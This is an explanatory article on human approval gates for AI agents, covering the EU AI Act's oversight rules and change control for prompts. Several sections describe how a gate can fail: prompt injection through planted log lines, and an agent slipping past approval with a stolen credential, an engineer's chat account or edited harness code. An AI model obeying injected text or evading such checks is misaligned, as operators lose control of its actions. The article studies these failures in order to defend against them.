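# Human approval requirements for AI systems: configuration changes, outputs and self-modification

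## The three requirements and the terms they use

A human approval requirement is a rule that an AI system may not take a certain step until a person has agreed to it. Lawmakers, standards bodies, software companies and AI safety researchers have written or proposed such rules, which differ mostly in the step that needs approval. One requirement covers changes to how a system is set up, such as a new version of the underlying model or wider permissions. Another covers what the system produces, such as a letter to a customer or a command that restarts a machine. The third covers changes that a system makes to itself, which some proposals would ban unless a person has approved them.

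### Models, harnesses and agents

The central part of a modern AI system is a model, a program that takes in text or other data and produces more of it. Training sets the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that determines its output for a given input. A model by itself can only produce output. To do anything else, it needs a harness, the software around it that provides instructions, memory, tools and limits.

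*Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) describes the harness's cycle. The harness builds a prompt from its instructions and the history so far and sends it to the model. The reply contains ordinary text or a tool call, which is a single request to do something outside the model, such as run a command or send a message. The harness checks the request against its permission rules, carries it out if they allow it, adds the result to the history and sends the next prompt. A tool call is only a proposal until the harness acts on it, so an approval gate can come before that action. The gate holds the proposed step until a person approves or rejects it, or until the request expires.

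An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, with the model choosing the steps instead of following a script. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent as planning, acting and observing in a loop until it finishes the task or needs a person's input.

Configuration means everything other than the user's request that sets how a system behaves: model version, instructions, tools, permissions and thresholds. Much of it is plain text. Many agents read a file of standing instructions, and Liu points out that editing this file changes the agent's behaviour without retraining the model. The harness, meaning the software around the model, can also matter a great deal. Liu cites an early demonstration on HumanEval, a programming test, in which an old OpenAI model, GPT-3.5, went from 48.1% to 95.1% accuracy once engineers let it work in an iterative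 loop. This is one benchmark and a weak model by current standards, but it shows that a rule covering only retraining would miss changes that greatly affect performance.

The operator is the person or organisation that runs a deployed AI system and is responsible for it. A reviewer is the person who approves or rejects a particular change, output or action.

### An agent that maintains servers

Suppose a company runs an online shop on rented servers and uses an agent to keep them working. Microsoft sells such an agent, called Azure SRE Agent (short for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running). Its documentation is detailed enough to show what each requirement means in practice.

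One case in Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations* starts at 3:47 a.m. with an alarm about high memory use in an application called prod-api. The agent finds that memory use has risen for two hours and reached 94%, and it finds no recent software release that would explain this. Its records show that a restart fixed a similar problem in January. It proposes a restart, lists this evidence and displays two buttons, Approve and Deny. Someone at the company presses Approve, the agent restarts the application, and memory use falls to 42%.

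This happens in what Microsoft calls Review mode. In Autonomous mode the agent would have restarted the application first and reported it afterwards. Even Review mode puts only some steps in front of a person:

| What the agent tries to do | What happens by default in Review mode |
|---|---|
| Read data, such as a list of servers | It runs at once |
| Change infrastructure: restart or resize a machine, assign an access role | It waits for an administrator |
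| Delete something, or use the vault that stores keys and passwords | The product blocks it |
| Send an email or post in a chat channel | It goes out without an approval prompt |

The email row comes from Microsoft's *Run modes*, where the Approve and Deny buttons apply only to infrastructure commands. An agent that needs permission to restart a machine may therefore email customers about the outage without asking anyone, unless the company adds its own rule. The agent's general setting defaults to Review, but each new incident response plan defaults to Autonomous.

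Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* specifies who may change the agent and who may approve its actions. An Author can write response plans and build custom versions of the agent but cannot approve its actions. A Standard User can request an action but can neither approve it nor build a custom agent. An Administrator can do all of these things, so the same person can change the agent's settings and approve its commands. These roles limit who can change the agent, but they don't require a second person to review a change before it takes effect.

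Configuration also determines which commands reach a reviewer. Microsoft's *Tool access policies* sets out rules that allow a tool call, deny it or make the agent ask first. Any user may add an "allow" rule for a single conversation, and "allow" takes priority over "ask". A user who has no power to approve a command can therefore apparently exempt it from approval, unless an administrator has denied it for everyone. A company that wants to enforce its approval requirements has to control changes to these rules too.

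Self-modification means a lasting change that a system makes to its own weights, instructions, memory, tools, permissions or harness. The server agent does a mild form of this every day. According to Microsoft's *Memory & Knowledge*, it keeps a folder of notes about the company's systems, adds what it learns and removes what it judges out of date. At the start of every conversation, the harness loads one of these files, limited to about 2,000 characters, into the agent's instructions. Microsoft describes no approval step for the notes, though people can read summaries of what the agent learnt from each session. PagerDuty's *SRE Agent Memory API now Generally Available* (2026) announces that teams using its rival product can likewise view, edit or redact what the agent has stored.

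Even an agent's notes can affect an approval. In the restart example, part of the evidence shown to the reviewer, the remark about January, came from the agent's own memory. If that note had been mistaken, the reviewer would have seen it as a reason to press Approve. An agent with wider access could make larger changes. If it could write to the place where the company keeps the harness's code, it could alter the check that makes it wait. A reviewer who approves a command that assigns an access role may also be giving the agent more power without noticing.

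### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe these arrangements as having a human "in the loop" or "on the loop", but they use the terms loosely. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) define them by cause and effect rather than position. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce its result without that person's contribution, and on the loop if the process produces its result by default but the person can prevent or change it. They compare the human in the loop to a gate and the human on the loop to a switch.

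A quick way to apply this is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. In Review mode the restart never takes place, whereas in Autonomous mode it does. The same test separates levels 5 and 6 on an established scale of automation that Baum and Laux discuss. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto it. Baum and Laux call this a difference in kind, although on the scale it is just one more degree of automation. Their view seems right for approval rules, because if an engineer sleeps through the alarm, the restart doesn't happen at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

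Being on the loop can mean several things in their scheme. An engineer might watch the agent live, ready to halt it. Someone might instead read the logs every Friday and adjust the settings, which affects only later decisions. Or the company might set limits beforehand on what the agent may do and revise them as it learns. If the company releases a batch of changes only after a weekly review, the reviewer can still stop each one before it takes effect, so delay alone does not separate these cases.

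The standard definition of "out of the loop" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes Human Rights Watch, which used the term in 2012 for robots that can select targets and use force without any human input or interaction. A server agent that ran with nobody able to step in would be the civilian equivalent.

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks the Department of Defense should stop using these terms. He objects first that the label depends on which process one treats as the loop. In the server example, the manager who approves the restart is in the loop for that command, but at most on the loop for the investigation that led to it. Baum and Laux concede this and ask people to say which process they mean. DiNapoli also objects that "in the loop" sets no standard for the human, since it applies equally to someone who presses a button every time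 a light comes on and someone who weighs the case.

Baum and Laux agree about the button-presser but draw a different conclusion. They hold that a compulsory sign-off puts a human in the loop even when it is routine, but that a person who signs off without judgement is not an overseer. They reserve "human oversight", the subject of Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for someone who is prepared and well placed to monitor a system and intervene. This usage seems better because the loop terms then indicate only whether the system can proceed without a person. How well the person does the job can be judged separately, from evidence.

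### Three traditions

Some of the confusion over terms comes from earlier work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) identifies three lines of work that now all apply to the person who supervises an AI agent.

The first is the supervision of automated machinery, especially aircraft. DiNapoli finds the phrase in a 1965 review for NASA that divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. In this tradition, the human is there to notice trouble and prevent harm. The tradition's best-known warning is the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine does more, its operator gets less practice and is least ready when the machine fails.

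Work on weapons contributed the idea of authorisation, meaning that a person must decide to use force. A US colonel told reporters in 2021 that the rules for countering small drones still required a human in the loop, and a White House framework of 2024 bars agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from decisions on nuclear weapons. But General Terrence O'Shaughnessy told a Senate committee in 2020 that the military had to move towards humans on the loop to decide "at the speed of relevance". DiNapoli illustrates the tension between speed and authorisation with C-RAM, an Army system that shoots down incoming rockets and shells. A human certifies the target, but has so little time that some observers already regard the human as out of the loop.

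In machine learning, the phrase instead means that a person supplies information from which a model learns, for example by labelling the training examples that are hardest for the model or by rating its answers. That person may have no power to stop anything. Developers have begun to replace some of this feedback with feedback from other AI models.

A person who approves an AI system's proposal may be doing three jobs at once: guarding against harm, authorising an action and producing a record that a developer could later train on. Mitchell and colleagues warn that combining these jobs could create a feedback loop. If a developer counts every approval as a success, including those from tired people, training could favour proposals that are easy to skim and accept. They do not report having observed such a loop.

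### What an approval is for

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine roles that lawmakers might want a human to play in an automated decision. Some, such as preserving jobs or slowing the process down, have little to do with the quality of the decision. Four purposes matter most for approval gates.

The obvious reason to require human approval is to catch errors. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that accused people of fraud and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involved. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% in cases a person had reviewed. The comparison is rough because the reviewed cases may have differed from the rest. Even if human review accounts for the whole improvement, it was a poor check, since 44% of the accusations were still false.

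An approval can also assign responsibility even if it catches no errors. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker, killing ten sailors. The crew had lost track of which station was steering, partly because the new touch-screen system showed this in very small type. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, but nobody who developed or introduced the system is known to have faced consequences. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns of "scapegoating" in such arrangements, where the failure is often outside the human's control.

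Human approval is also meant to protect the people a decision affects. They may want someone who can change the outcome to give them a reason or hear their response. European law gives people a right to human intervention in certain automated decisions, but Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* notes that no guidance exists on how to judge the quality of the review.

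The fourth purpose is to keep people able to stop a system or take over from it. Airline pilots have that power in principle. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 Max crashes killed 346 people after an automated flight-control system malfunctioned. The pilots' training materials lacked adequate information about the system because Boeing had misled the US aviation regulator about it.

A single gate can serve one of these purposes and fail another. If the manager approves the restart from bed after a glance at the phone, and the restart cuts off several hundred customers in the middle of paying, the company's records show who was responsible, but the approval didn't catch the error. If the agent proposes to lock an employee's account after a security alert, a careful reviewer may confirm that the alert is genuine, but the employee has still heard no reason and had no chance to reply. The power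 to stop an action can also do harm. If the manager never wakes up, the shop goes down while a restart that was the right remedy waits for approval.

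## How a human approval step works

A request to delete a database shows in detail how an approval gate works. Microsoft's server agent blocks deletions outright, so this example comes from a different design. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes it for agents that work on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many servers. The paper includes no measurements of the design, so it can explain how a gate works but not how often one fails.

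### One request to delete a database

Suppose the online shop runs its server agent behind such a gate. One night an alarm reports that a database server is 92% full. The agent finds a database called orders-copy in the staging environment, where engineers test changes before customers see them. Nobody has changed its contents for six weeks. The agent assumes it is a forgotten copy, and the model produces a call to the delete_database tool with the name "orders-copy" and the environment "staging".

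The call goes to a gateway, a separate program that all the agent's tool calls must pass through. The gateway sends the details of the call (the agent, user, tool and arguments) to a policy engine, which applies written rules and returns one of three results: allow, refuse, or allow after approval. Under Podala Narasimha's rules, an agent may read data freely, needs approval to delete something in staging, and may not delete anything in production, the live system. The rules have to cover the arguments as well as the tool's name, because the same tool can make a routine cut from four running copies of an application to three or take the application offline by cutting it to zero.

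The deletion needs approval, so the gateway suspends the call and alerts the engineer on duty. Nothing has reached the database server yet.

What the engineer sees next matters a great deal. Podala Narasimha would show who made the request, the agent's reason, the exact arguments and the result of a dry run, which lists what the command would change without changing it. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, argue that a bare "Allow this action?" leaves the original problem unsolved. They would add the kind of data affected, the earlier material that influenced the request, the limits of the authority the agent holds, and choices beyond yes and no, such as editing the arguments. For orders-copy, a good screen might look like this:

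| What the engineer sees | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Delete database orders-copy in staging | The suspended call itself |
| "Forgotten copy, unchanged for six weeks" | The agent |
| 41 tables, 210 GB, includes customer addresses | A dry run on the database server |
| Last read 20 minutes ago by the finance reports | The database server's own records |
| No backup | The backup system |
| Approve once, edit, deny | The gateway |

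The agent checked when the contents last changed but not when anyone last read them. The finance team's reports depend on this database, and the engineer would probably have approved the deletion without the row about reads. She presses Deny, and the gateway returns the refusal to the agent as the result of its call.

If she had approved the call, the gateway would have checked that it still matched the approval and passed it to a tool server, the program that holds the database password. Podala Narasimha describes a similar request that is carried out, to restart a checkout application with a high error rate. The on-duty engineer approves that exact call, the gateway forwards it with a credential that carries the requester's authority, and Kubernetes checks it again against its own access rules before the restart. A single trace records every step from the alarm to the final change.

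The log should include refusals and edits as well as completed actions. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), recommends in its guide to human oversight that a system record both the action it proposed and the action the responsible person took. If the engineer had changed the request to "compress orders-copy", a log of only the compression would not show that the agent had proposed deleting the data.

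### When nobody answers

The engineer may also be asleep and not respond. Podala Narasimha's design gives each approval an expiry time but has no rule for unanswered requests, so whoever builds the gate has to choose one. The gateway could refuse the request after, say, 30 minutes, pass it to a second engineer, or let it go ahead.

A gate that allows the deletion after 30 minutes without a reply no longer puts a human in the loop under Baum and Laux's test. Refusal is the better default for a deletion, because the company can tolerate a nearly full disk overnight but may never recover the data. An urgent restart is harder because the delay does damage, so it makes sense to call a second person well before the request expires. The agent should also get different messages for "expired" and "denied". Otherwise it may treat an unanswered request as a refusal, or retry a request that someone denied.

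### Keeping the agent from going round the gate

An instruction such as "always ask before deleting anything" is text that the model usually follows, so it doesn't count as a gate. An attacker can add competing text through prompt injection, by planting instructions in something the agent will read. Podala Narasimha gives the example of a log line containing an instruction for any agent reading it to free capacity by scaling the checkout application to zero. The design therefore assumes the worst case, in which an attacker fully controls which tools the agent calls and with what arguments, and is judged by whether the gate would still block unapproved actions.

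To keep an agent from bypassing approval, the gateway has to be outside the model and on the only route to the tools. In Podala Narasimha's design, the agent has no network connection to the system that controls the servers and never sees a password. If an agent had the database password in its memory, it could connect to the database directly without going through the gateway. Kubernetes also applies some of the same limits, so if an agent stole a credential and got past the gateway, Kubernetes would still refuse requests that exceed those limits. The approval must also travel by a protected route, because an agent with access to the engineer's chat account could press Approve itself.

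Surapani and colleagues compare six places to put the check, from a guard next to the model to the database or other service that receives the final command. A check close to the model can take account of the task and the conversation, but a call that takes another path avoids it. A check at the database is hard to avoid, but often the only information available there is whose credential the call carries, not why the agent made it. Surapani and colleagues recommend checks at several points. For a deletion, that could mean a gateway that requires approval and a database account that cannot delete anything in production, even if the gateway allows it.

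The gateway should also refuse whatever its rules don't mention. Podala Narasimha's sample rules refuse by default and then list exceptions, but they leave one out. An accompanying table lets agents restart applications automatically in the development environment, where engineers write and test code, but no sample rule allows it, so the gateway would refuse. An engineer would notice the refusal and fix the rule. If the rules had allowed commands by default, a similar gap in the part about production could have let a harmful command through, and perhaps nobody would have noticed until it did damage. Similarly, the sample rule for Kubernetes makes it reject a request if the check itself fails.

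### Tying the approval to one exact call

An engineer who approves deleting orders-copy has not approved deleting orders, the live database with a similar name. A weak gate might record only that she approved delete_database for this session. Podala Narasimha uses a hash to tie the approval to the exact call.

A hash is a short string of fixed length that a program computes from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and the slightest change gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can in practice find two different pieces of data that share a hash. When the gateway suspends a call, it computes

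h = H(tool, arguments)

where H is the hash function, and stores h with the request. The engineer's approval applies to h. Just before execution, the gateway computes h′ from the call it is about to forward, and it goes ahead only if h′ = h and the approval has not expired. If the agent, or an attacker who controls it, has replaced "orders-copy" with "orders" in the meantime, the two hashes differ and the gateway refuses.

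The gateway must put the arguments into a standard form before hashing them, because "name, environment" and "environment, name" mean the same thing but give different hashes. It must also generate the engineer's screen from the same data that it hashes. If the screen showed a summary written by the agent instead, the hash would cover a command that she had never read.

A hash of the tool and arguments also has gaps, including reuse of an approval for the same action. Two requests to restart the same application have the same hash, so an approval for one restart would also match another restart ten minutes later. The expiry time limits this reuse, but to prevent it the gateway has to mark each approval as used. Podala Narasimha's description covers only reuse for a different action.

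The database can also change between approval and execution. If a colleague loads new test data into orders-copy after the engineer approves the deletion, the call and its hash stay the same, but the deletion will also destroy data she never saw. A short expiry time on the approval reduces this risk. For a deletion, the gateway could also repeat the dry run just before execution and ask for approval again if the result has changed.

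The tool can also change. In Podala Narasimha's design, the gateway stores a hash of each tool's description and blocks a tool server if a description changes. However, Surapani and colleagues warn that a tool's code can change and no longer match its description, even when the description stays the same. A company therefore also needs to control which version of the code runs.

### Evidence that does not come from the agent

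These checks don't help if the engineer approves the exact command that will run, but for a false reason. Suppose an attacker plants a note in a log saying that orders-copy is obsolete. The agent reads the note and repeats the claim as its reason for the deletion. The call matches its hash and the approval is fresh, but the engineer sees a sensible explanation that the attacker in effect wrote.

The table includes rows from the database server and the backup system for this case. The gateway should fetch them directly instead of asking the agent. Surapani and colleagues similarly argue that when an automatic rule depends on facts the model supplies, such as the purpose of a call or the sensitivity of the data, the model is helping to decide its own permissions. They also want reviewers to see which sources influenced a request. A useful warning next to the agent's reason would be "Based on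 a log line that any application can write."

Direct evidence has limits too. A dry run can list the tables that a change would delete, but it can't show that an accountant planned to use one of them on Friday. Podala Narasimha concedes that rules can forbid arguments known to be bad but can't determine whether a permitted action is wise, and that leaving this judgement to people causes delays and approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention because they receive too many requests.

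### Review afterwards and escalation

Requiring approval before every action takes a lot of reviewers' time. If an agent makes 200 changes a day and each takes two minutes to check, reviewing them takes 6 hours and 40 minutes, nearly all of it spent on harmless changes.

The company could let the agent act and then have someone review the log the next morning. This may be good enough for an unnecessary restart, since the application comes back by itself, but it works for a deletion only if the company can restore the data. Surapani and colleagues point out that monitoring after the event supports an audit but cannot prevent an irreversible effect.

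Sometimes the company can change the action so that later review works. If the tool took orders-copy offline for two weeks before erasing it, the finance team would complain about its broken report while the data still existed. Where possible, Podala Narasimha prefers that an agent propose an edit to the files that describe how the servers should be set up, rather than change the servers directly. A person reads and accepts the edit, other software applies it, and the files' history makes it easy to undo. The person still approves the change before it takes effect. This takes longer than pressing one of two buttons on a phone at night, but it gives the reviewer a better view of the change.

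Escalation is a compromise in which the agent normally acts alone and a person steps in when certain signs appear. Surapani and colleagues suggest scoring each call on several kinds of risk, including what the action does, what it affects, whether untrusted text influenced it and whether the agent is behaving unusually. They would keep prohibitions that no score can override. The score must also account for earlier steps, because reading a confidential file and sending an email may each be harmless alone but leak the file when combined.

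Reviewing only flagged changes saves time, but some harmful changes may go unreviewed, depending on how good the trigger is. If 4 of the 200 daily changes are harmful, and the trigger flags 3 of them along with 17 harmless ones, a person checks 20 changes in 40 minutes but never sees the fourth harmful change. If every change needed approval, a reviewer would see all four, but might not recognise them as harmful.

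Escalation can also catch problems that single approvals miss. Podala Narasimha describes an agent that keeps restarting an application when the fault is in a database the application relies on. A reviewer who sees one request at a time might approve every restart, because each looks reasonable. The design includes a "circuit breaker", which stops the agent and calls a person after several failed repairs of the same thing, after repeated refusals, or when a change doesn't improve the problem that set off the alarm.

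These methods work best together. The shop could require approval for deletions, use the circuit breaker for restarts and read through the remaining changes once a day.

### What the AI Act requires of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known legal requirement for human oversight, but it does not prescribe any of these mechanisms. Its oversight rules apply to "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can qualify in two ways. It may be a product that is covered by certain EU product laws and needs an outside assessment, or a safety component of such a product. Or it may have one of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, in areas such as recruitment, education, policing, border control and critical infrastructure. An agent that maintains an online shop's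 servers is probably not high-risk, but one with a safety function in a power grid could be.

The Act splits the work between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it and is called the operator in the terms used here. Article 14 is mainly about design. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, consolidated to 27 July 2026, the provider must supply a high-risk system in such a way that the people who oversee it can, "as appropriate and proportionate":

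- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

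AESIA's guide gives the example of a system that proposes how much aid a family should receive. An official overseeing it would need to know, for instance, that it often misjudges irregular incomes, notice when a proposal doesn't fit the family's circumstances, and be able to set a different amount. An official who can do these things may still do them poorly. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch, and an overseer who is aware of automation bias may still be influenced by it.

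AESIA suggests that the provider build in a "forced error" mode, which deliberately produces some wrong proposals, such as an aid amount out of line with a family's income, so that the deployer can see whether staff notice. AESIA would allow this only in test environments, because a deliberate mistake in live use could cause a real one. That restriction is sensible, but people who know they are in a test may look harder than they would in normal work.

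Under the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In the server example, the engineer would need more than the right to press Approve. She would also have to understand what she was approving and be free to refuse. The article doesn't define "support", but someone with ten seconds per request probably wouldn't have enough of it.

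The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. It must report serious incidents immediately. It must keep the system's automatic logs, where it controls them, for at least six months, so an approval gate's log has a legal role as well as a practical one. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace, and deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that the system is being used.

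### Does Article 14 require approval of every action?

Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use, with measures that match the risks, the system's level of autonomy and the context. The text doesn't support the common reading that a person must approve everything the system does. The overseer's power to "reverse" an output suggests that some outputs will take effect before anyone has reviewed them. A stop button also makes more sense for a system that runs by itself than for one that waits for permission at every step.

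The strongest evidence that Article 14 does not require human approval of every action is in paragraph 5. That paragraph prohibits any action until people have confirmed it, but only for remote biometric identification systems, and it introduces this rule with the words "in addition". If the article already required such approval for every action, paragraph 5 would have needed to add only a second person.

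Article 14 can still make an approval step necessary, depending on the facts of the case. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If a wrong output could do irreversible harm within seconds, reviewing the log days later would not achieve that, and approval beforehand may be the only measure that does. A provider that chooses a lighter arrangement should be able to explain why it is enough.

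AESIA's guide, which is not legally binding, goes further than the text. It describes a human in the loop as "usually recommended" for high-risk uses, even when the number of actions is large. It describes a human on the loop, which it defines as intervention after the action, as "not particularly recommended", because the harm to people's rights may be hard to reverse. This is a good argument against relying on later review, but a weaker one against having a person who watches live and can step in.

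The guide also notes that many systems take too many actions for a person to intervene in each one. In another of its examples, a doctor must validate each insulin dose that a system proposes before the patient takes it. This is workable for a few doses a day, but a doctor could not approve every change made by a pump that adjusted the dose every few minutes. A preset dose limit with an alarm might be a better safeguard for such a pump.

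### The two-person check

Paragraph 5 of Article 14 covers systems that identify people at a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd against a list. The deployer may not act or make a decision based on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule restricts only how the deployer uses a match, so the system can continue matching faces without this approval.

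The word "separately" matters because two people catch more false matches when neither relies on the other's decision. Suppose each checker recognises 80% of false matches. If they work independently, both will miss only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of them. If the second person just signs whatever the first has signed, the figure stays at 20%. Real checkers who work apart will probably miss between 4% and 20%, because the same blurred picture can mislead both. Independent checks also reject more true matches. If each checker wrongly rejects 10% of them, together they reject 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%.

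Systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum are exempt from the check, but only where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. AESIA names government and security work, such as border control, as the common uses of biometric identification, so the exemption could cover many of the systems the check was written for.

Article 26 has a different rule for searches through recorded material. Police who use such a system to look for a particular suspect need authorisation from a court or an administrative authority, either beforehand or within 48 hours, unless they are making a first identification from objective and verifiable facts. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the personal data linked to the search. Because police may search before they have permission, this rule is not always an approval gate. The article also forbids police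 from relying solely on the system's output to make a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone.

### Human approval does not change a system's category

Under the Commission's draft guidelines, published in May 2026, putting a person in charge of the final decision does not exempt a system from the high-risk rules. According to a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk because it cannot change the purpose and area for which the provider intends the system. Software meant to rank job applicants stays in the category even if a recruiter approves every rejection. This makes sense because human oversight is one of the duties that come with high-risk status, and fulfilling the duty should not cancel it.

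Under the draft, the Commission would similarly treat several parts, including agents that coordinate linked actions, as a single system if their combined purpose or joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. A company could not avoid the rules by having one agent score applicants and another write the rejections.

Article 6(3) separately exempts listed systems that, under certain conditions, pose no significant risk of harm. A provider that relies on this exemption must document its assessment before putting the system on the market. The draft guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The draft guidelines cover only classification, and the European Commission plans further guidelines on the requirements. The compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission promised a final version of the classification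 guidelines by the end of 2026.

### When the duties begin

Articles 14 and 26 are law, but they don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. (Arthur Cox's summary wrongly gives 2026 as the original date for products too.) According to the regulation's preamble, the dates moved because the technical standards and the national authorities that will enforce the rules were late.

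Some details may still change for products. The regulation lets the Commission limit particular duties, including human oversight, where another EU product law already gives equal protection. It also moves machinery largely out of the AI Act and has the Commission add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

A system already on the market when the rules start to apply is covered only if its design changes significantly after that date. The Commission's May draft still gave 2 August 2026 as the cut-off, but the final regulation ties it to the new dates. If one unit is sold before the cut-off, later units of the same type and model are treated the same way. A recruitment tool that a private company first sells in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Articles 14 and 26 for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August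 2030 regardless. For other systems, much depends on what counts as a significant change, and the law firm COBALT points out that the regulation does not make this clear.

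## Review of configuration changes and model updates

The size of an edit is a poor guide to how much it changes an AI system. Suppose the online shop also runs an assistant that answers customers and can pay refunds. Its system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness places before every conversation, includes the line "Offer a refund if the customer is entitled to one." A manager thinks this sounds stiff and changes it to "Offer a refund if the customer asks for one." If 120 customers typically ask for a refund each day and only 40 are entitled to it, the assistant may now pay all 120. At an average of €50 each, the 80 extra refunds would cost the shop €4,000 a day.

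The edit leaves the model's weights unchanged but affects every conversation once it goes live. A newer model with the old instructions might have changed the refunds much less.

### What counts as configuration

A company can only review a change if it realises that the thing being changed is part of the configuration. For the shop's assistant, the list is longer than most people would expect:

| Part of the configuration | A small change | What could happen |
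|---|---|---|
| System prompt | "is entitled to" becomes "asks for" | Refunds triple |
| Model version | The supplier replaces its March version with its June version | The assistant writes better but ignores one instruction |
| Tools | Someone adds a tool that looks up any customer's orders | One customer sees another's address |
| Permissions | The refund limit rises from €100 to €1,000 | A single mistake can cost ten times as much |
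| Thresholds | The fraud check flags scores above 0.9 instead of 0.8 | Fewer suspicious refunds reach a person |
| Reference documents | Last year's returns policy stays in the folder | The assistant promises terms that no longer exist |
| Harness code | The harness drops the oldest messages sooner | The model loses sight of the original complaint |

Nobody edits anything in the reference documents example. The returns policy changed, the folder didn't, and the assistant is now wrong.

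Podala Narasimha points out that an agent's behaviour depends on the model, the prompt and everything it reads during a task, so nobody can review that behaviour in advance as they would ordinary code. The shop controls what goes into its policy folder but not what customers write in their emails, so even a perfect review of the configuration covers only some of what determines the assistant's behaviour.

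### Change control for an edited prompt

Change control is the procedure for recording, assessing, approving, testing and, if necessary, undoing a change. A widely used version is CM-3, the control on configuration changes in SP 800-53, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue of security and privacy controls. According to CSF Tools' *CM-3*, an organisation must decide which types of change to control, review each proposal, and approve or reject it with explicit attention to security and privacy. It must also record the decision, carry out the approved change, keep the records and monitor the whole process.

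CM-3 applies to information systems in general, so each organisation has to decide whether the control covers prompts. If the shop lists software releases but treats the system prompt as website text, it can follow its procedure exactly and never review the refund edit.

If the list includes prompts, the procedure starts from a baseline, which is a record of the system's approved state. For the assistant, the baseline includes the exact text of the prompt and the model version, tools, permissions, thresholds and documents in use. Without that record, nobody can be sure what an edit changed or what to restore if it goes wrong.

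The manager then submits a proposal that shows the old line, the new line and the reason for the change. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3* reproduces NIST's description of the process, which begins with proposal and justification. The reason is useful here because it doesn't match the edit. The manager wanted a friendlier tone, but the new line changes who gets a refund.

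The next step is the impact assessment, which has its own control, CM-4. Open Security Architecture's version of the control includes working out how a change might affect existing safeguards and whether the system needs more. For the refund line, someone should find out how much the assistant can pay without a person's agreement and whether any later check would stop a wrong payment. The edit is a nuisance if an accountant approves every refund, but a serious problem if the payment goes straight to the customer's card.

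Someone then approves or rejects the change. NIST mentions boards that do this for an organisation, but CM-3 doesn't require the approver to be someone other than the author. The shop should add that rule, because the manager already believes the two lines mean the same thing. One colleague who deals with returns would probably be enough. Open Security Architecture lists a stricter, optional addition to CM-3 that covers automatically prohibiting changes. The shop could apply it by having the harness load only prompts with a recorded approval.

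#### Testing the new prompt

Testing is best done before approval, because a reviewer can't fully predict a prompt's effects by reading it. CM-4 has an optional addition for a separate test environment, where the shop can run old conversations through both prompts without paying real refunds. The shop should run each conversation several times, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Including customers with no right to a refund in the test set would reveal the new line's effect almost immediately.

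Rarer faults are much harder to find this way. If a new prompt causes a bad answer in 1 of every 100 conversations, a test of 200 independent conversations has about a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of missing it. For a fault in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, the chance is about 82%.

A staged release can reveal faults that the tests missed. The shop might use the new prompt for 50 of its 1,000 daily conversations (5%) and keep the old one for the rest. To have a 95% chance of seeing the 1-in-100 fault at least once, it needs about 300 conversations, which takes six days. For the 1-in-1,000 fault, it needs about 3,000 conversations, which takes two months. Few companies would wait that long to change a prompt, so a staged release is mainly useful for limiting how many customers a bad change affects.

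Monitoring catches a problem only if someone measures what the problem changes. Customers who receive undeserved refunds rarely complain, so complaints would not reveal the problem, but refunds per 100 conversations would rise from 4 to 12. Before the release starts, the shop should choose the refund rate that will stop it, while nobody is tempted to explain away a bad figure.

#### Rollback and emergencies

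Rollback means restoring the previous version. For a prompt this takes a minute, but it doesn't recover lost money, cancel promises to customers or remove notes that the assistant saved to its memory under the bad instructions. The rollback plan should list these effects as well as the old file. If the shop rents the model, it should also confirm that the old version is still available.

Some changes can't wait for prior review. Tarleton State University's *CM-3*, its own version of the control, includes emergency changes in the procedure. If a customer discovers a phrase that makes the assistant pay any refund, the engineer on duty should be able to switch off the refund tool at once and have someone review the change in the morning.

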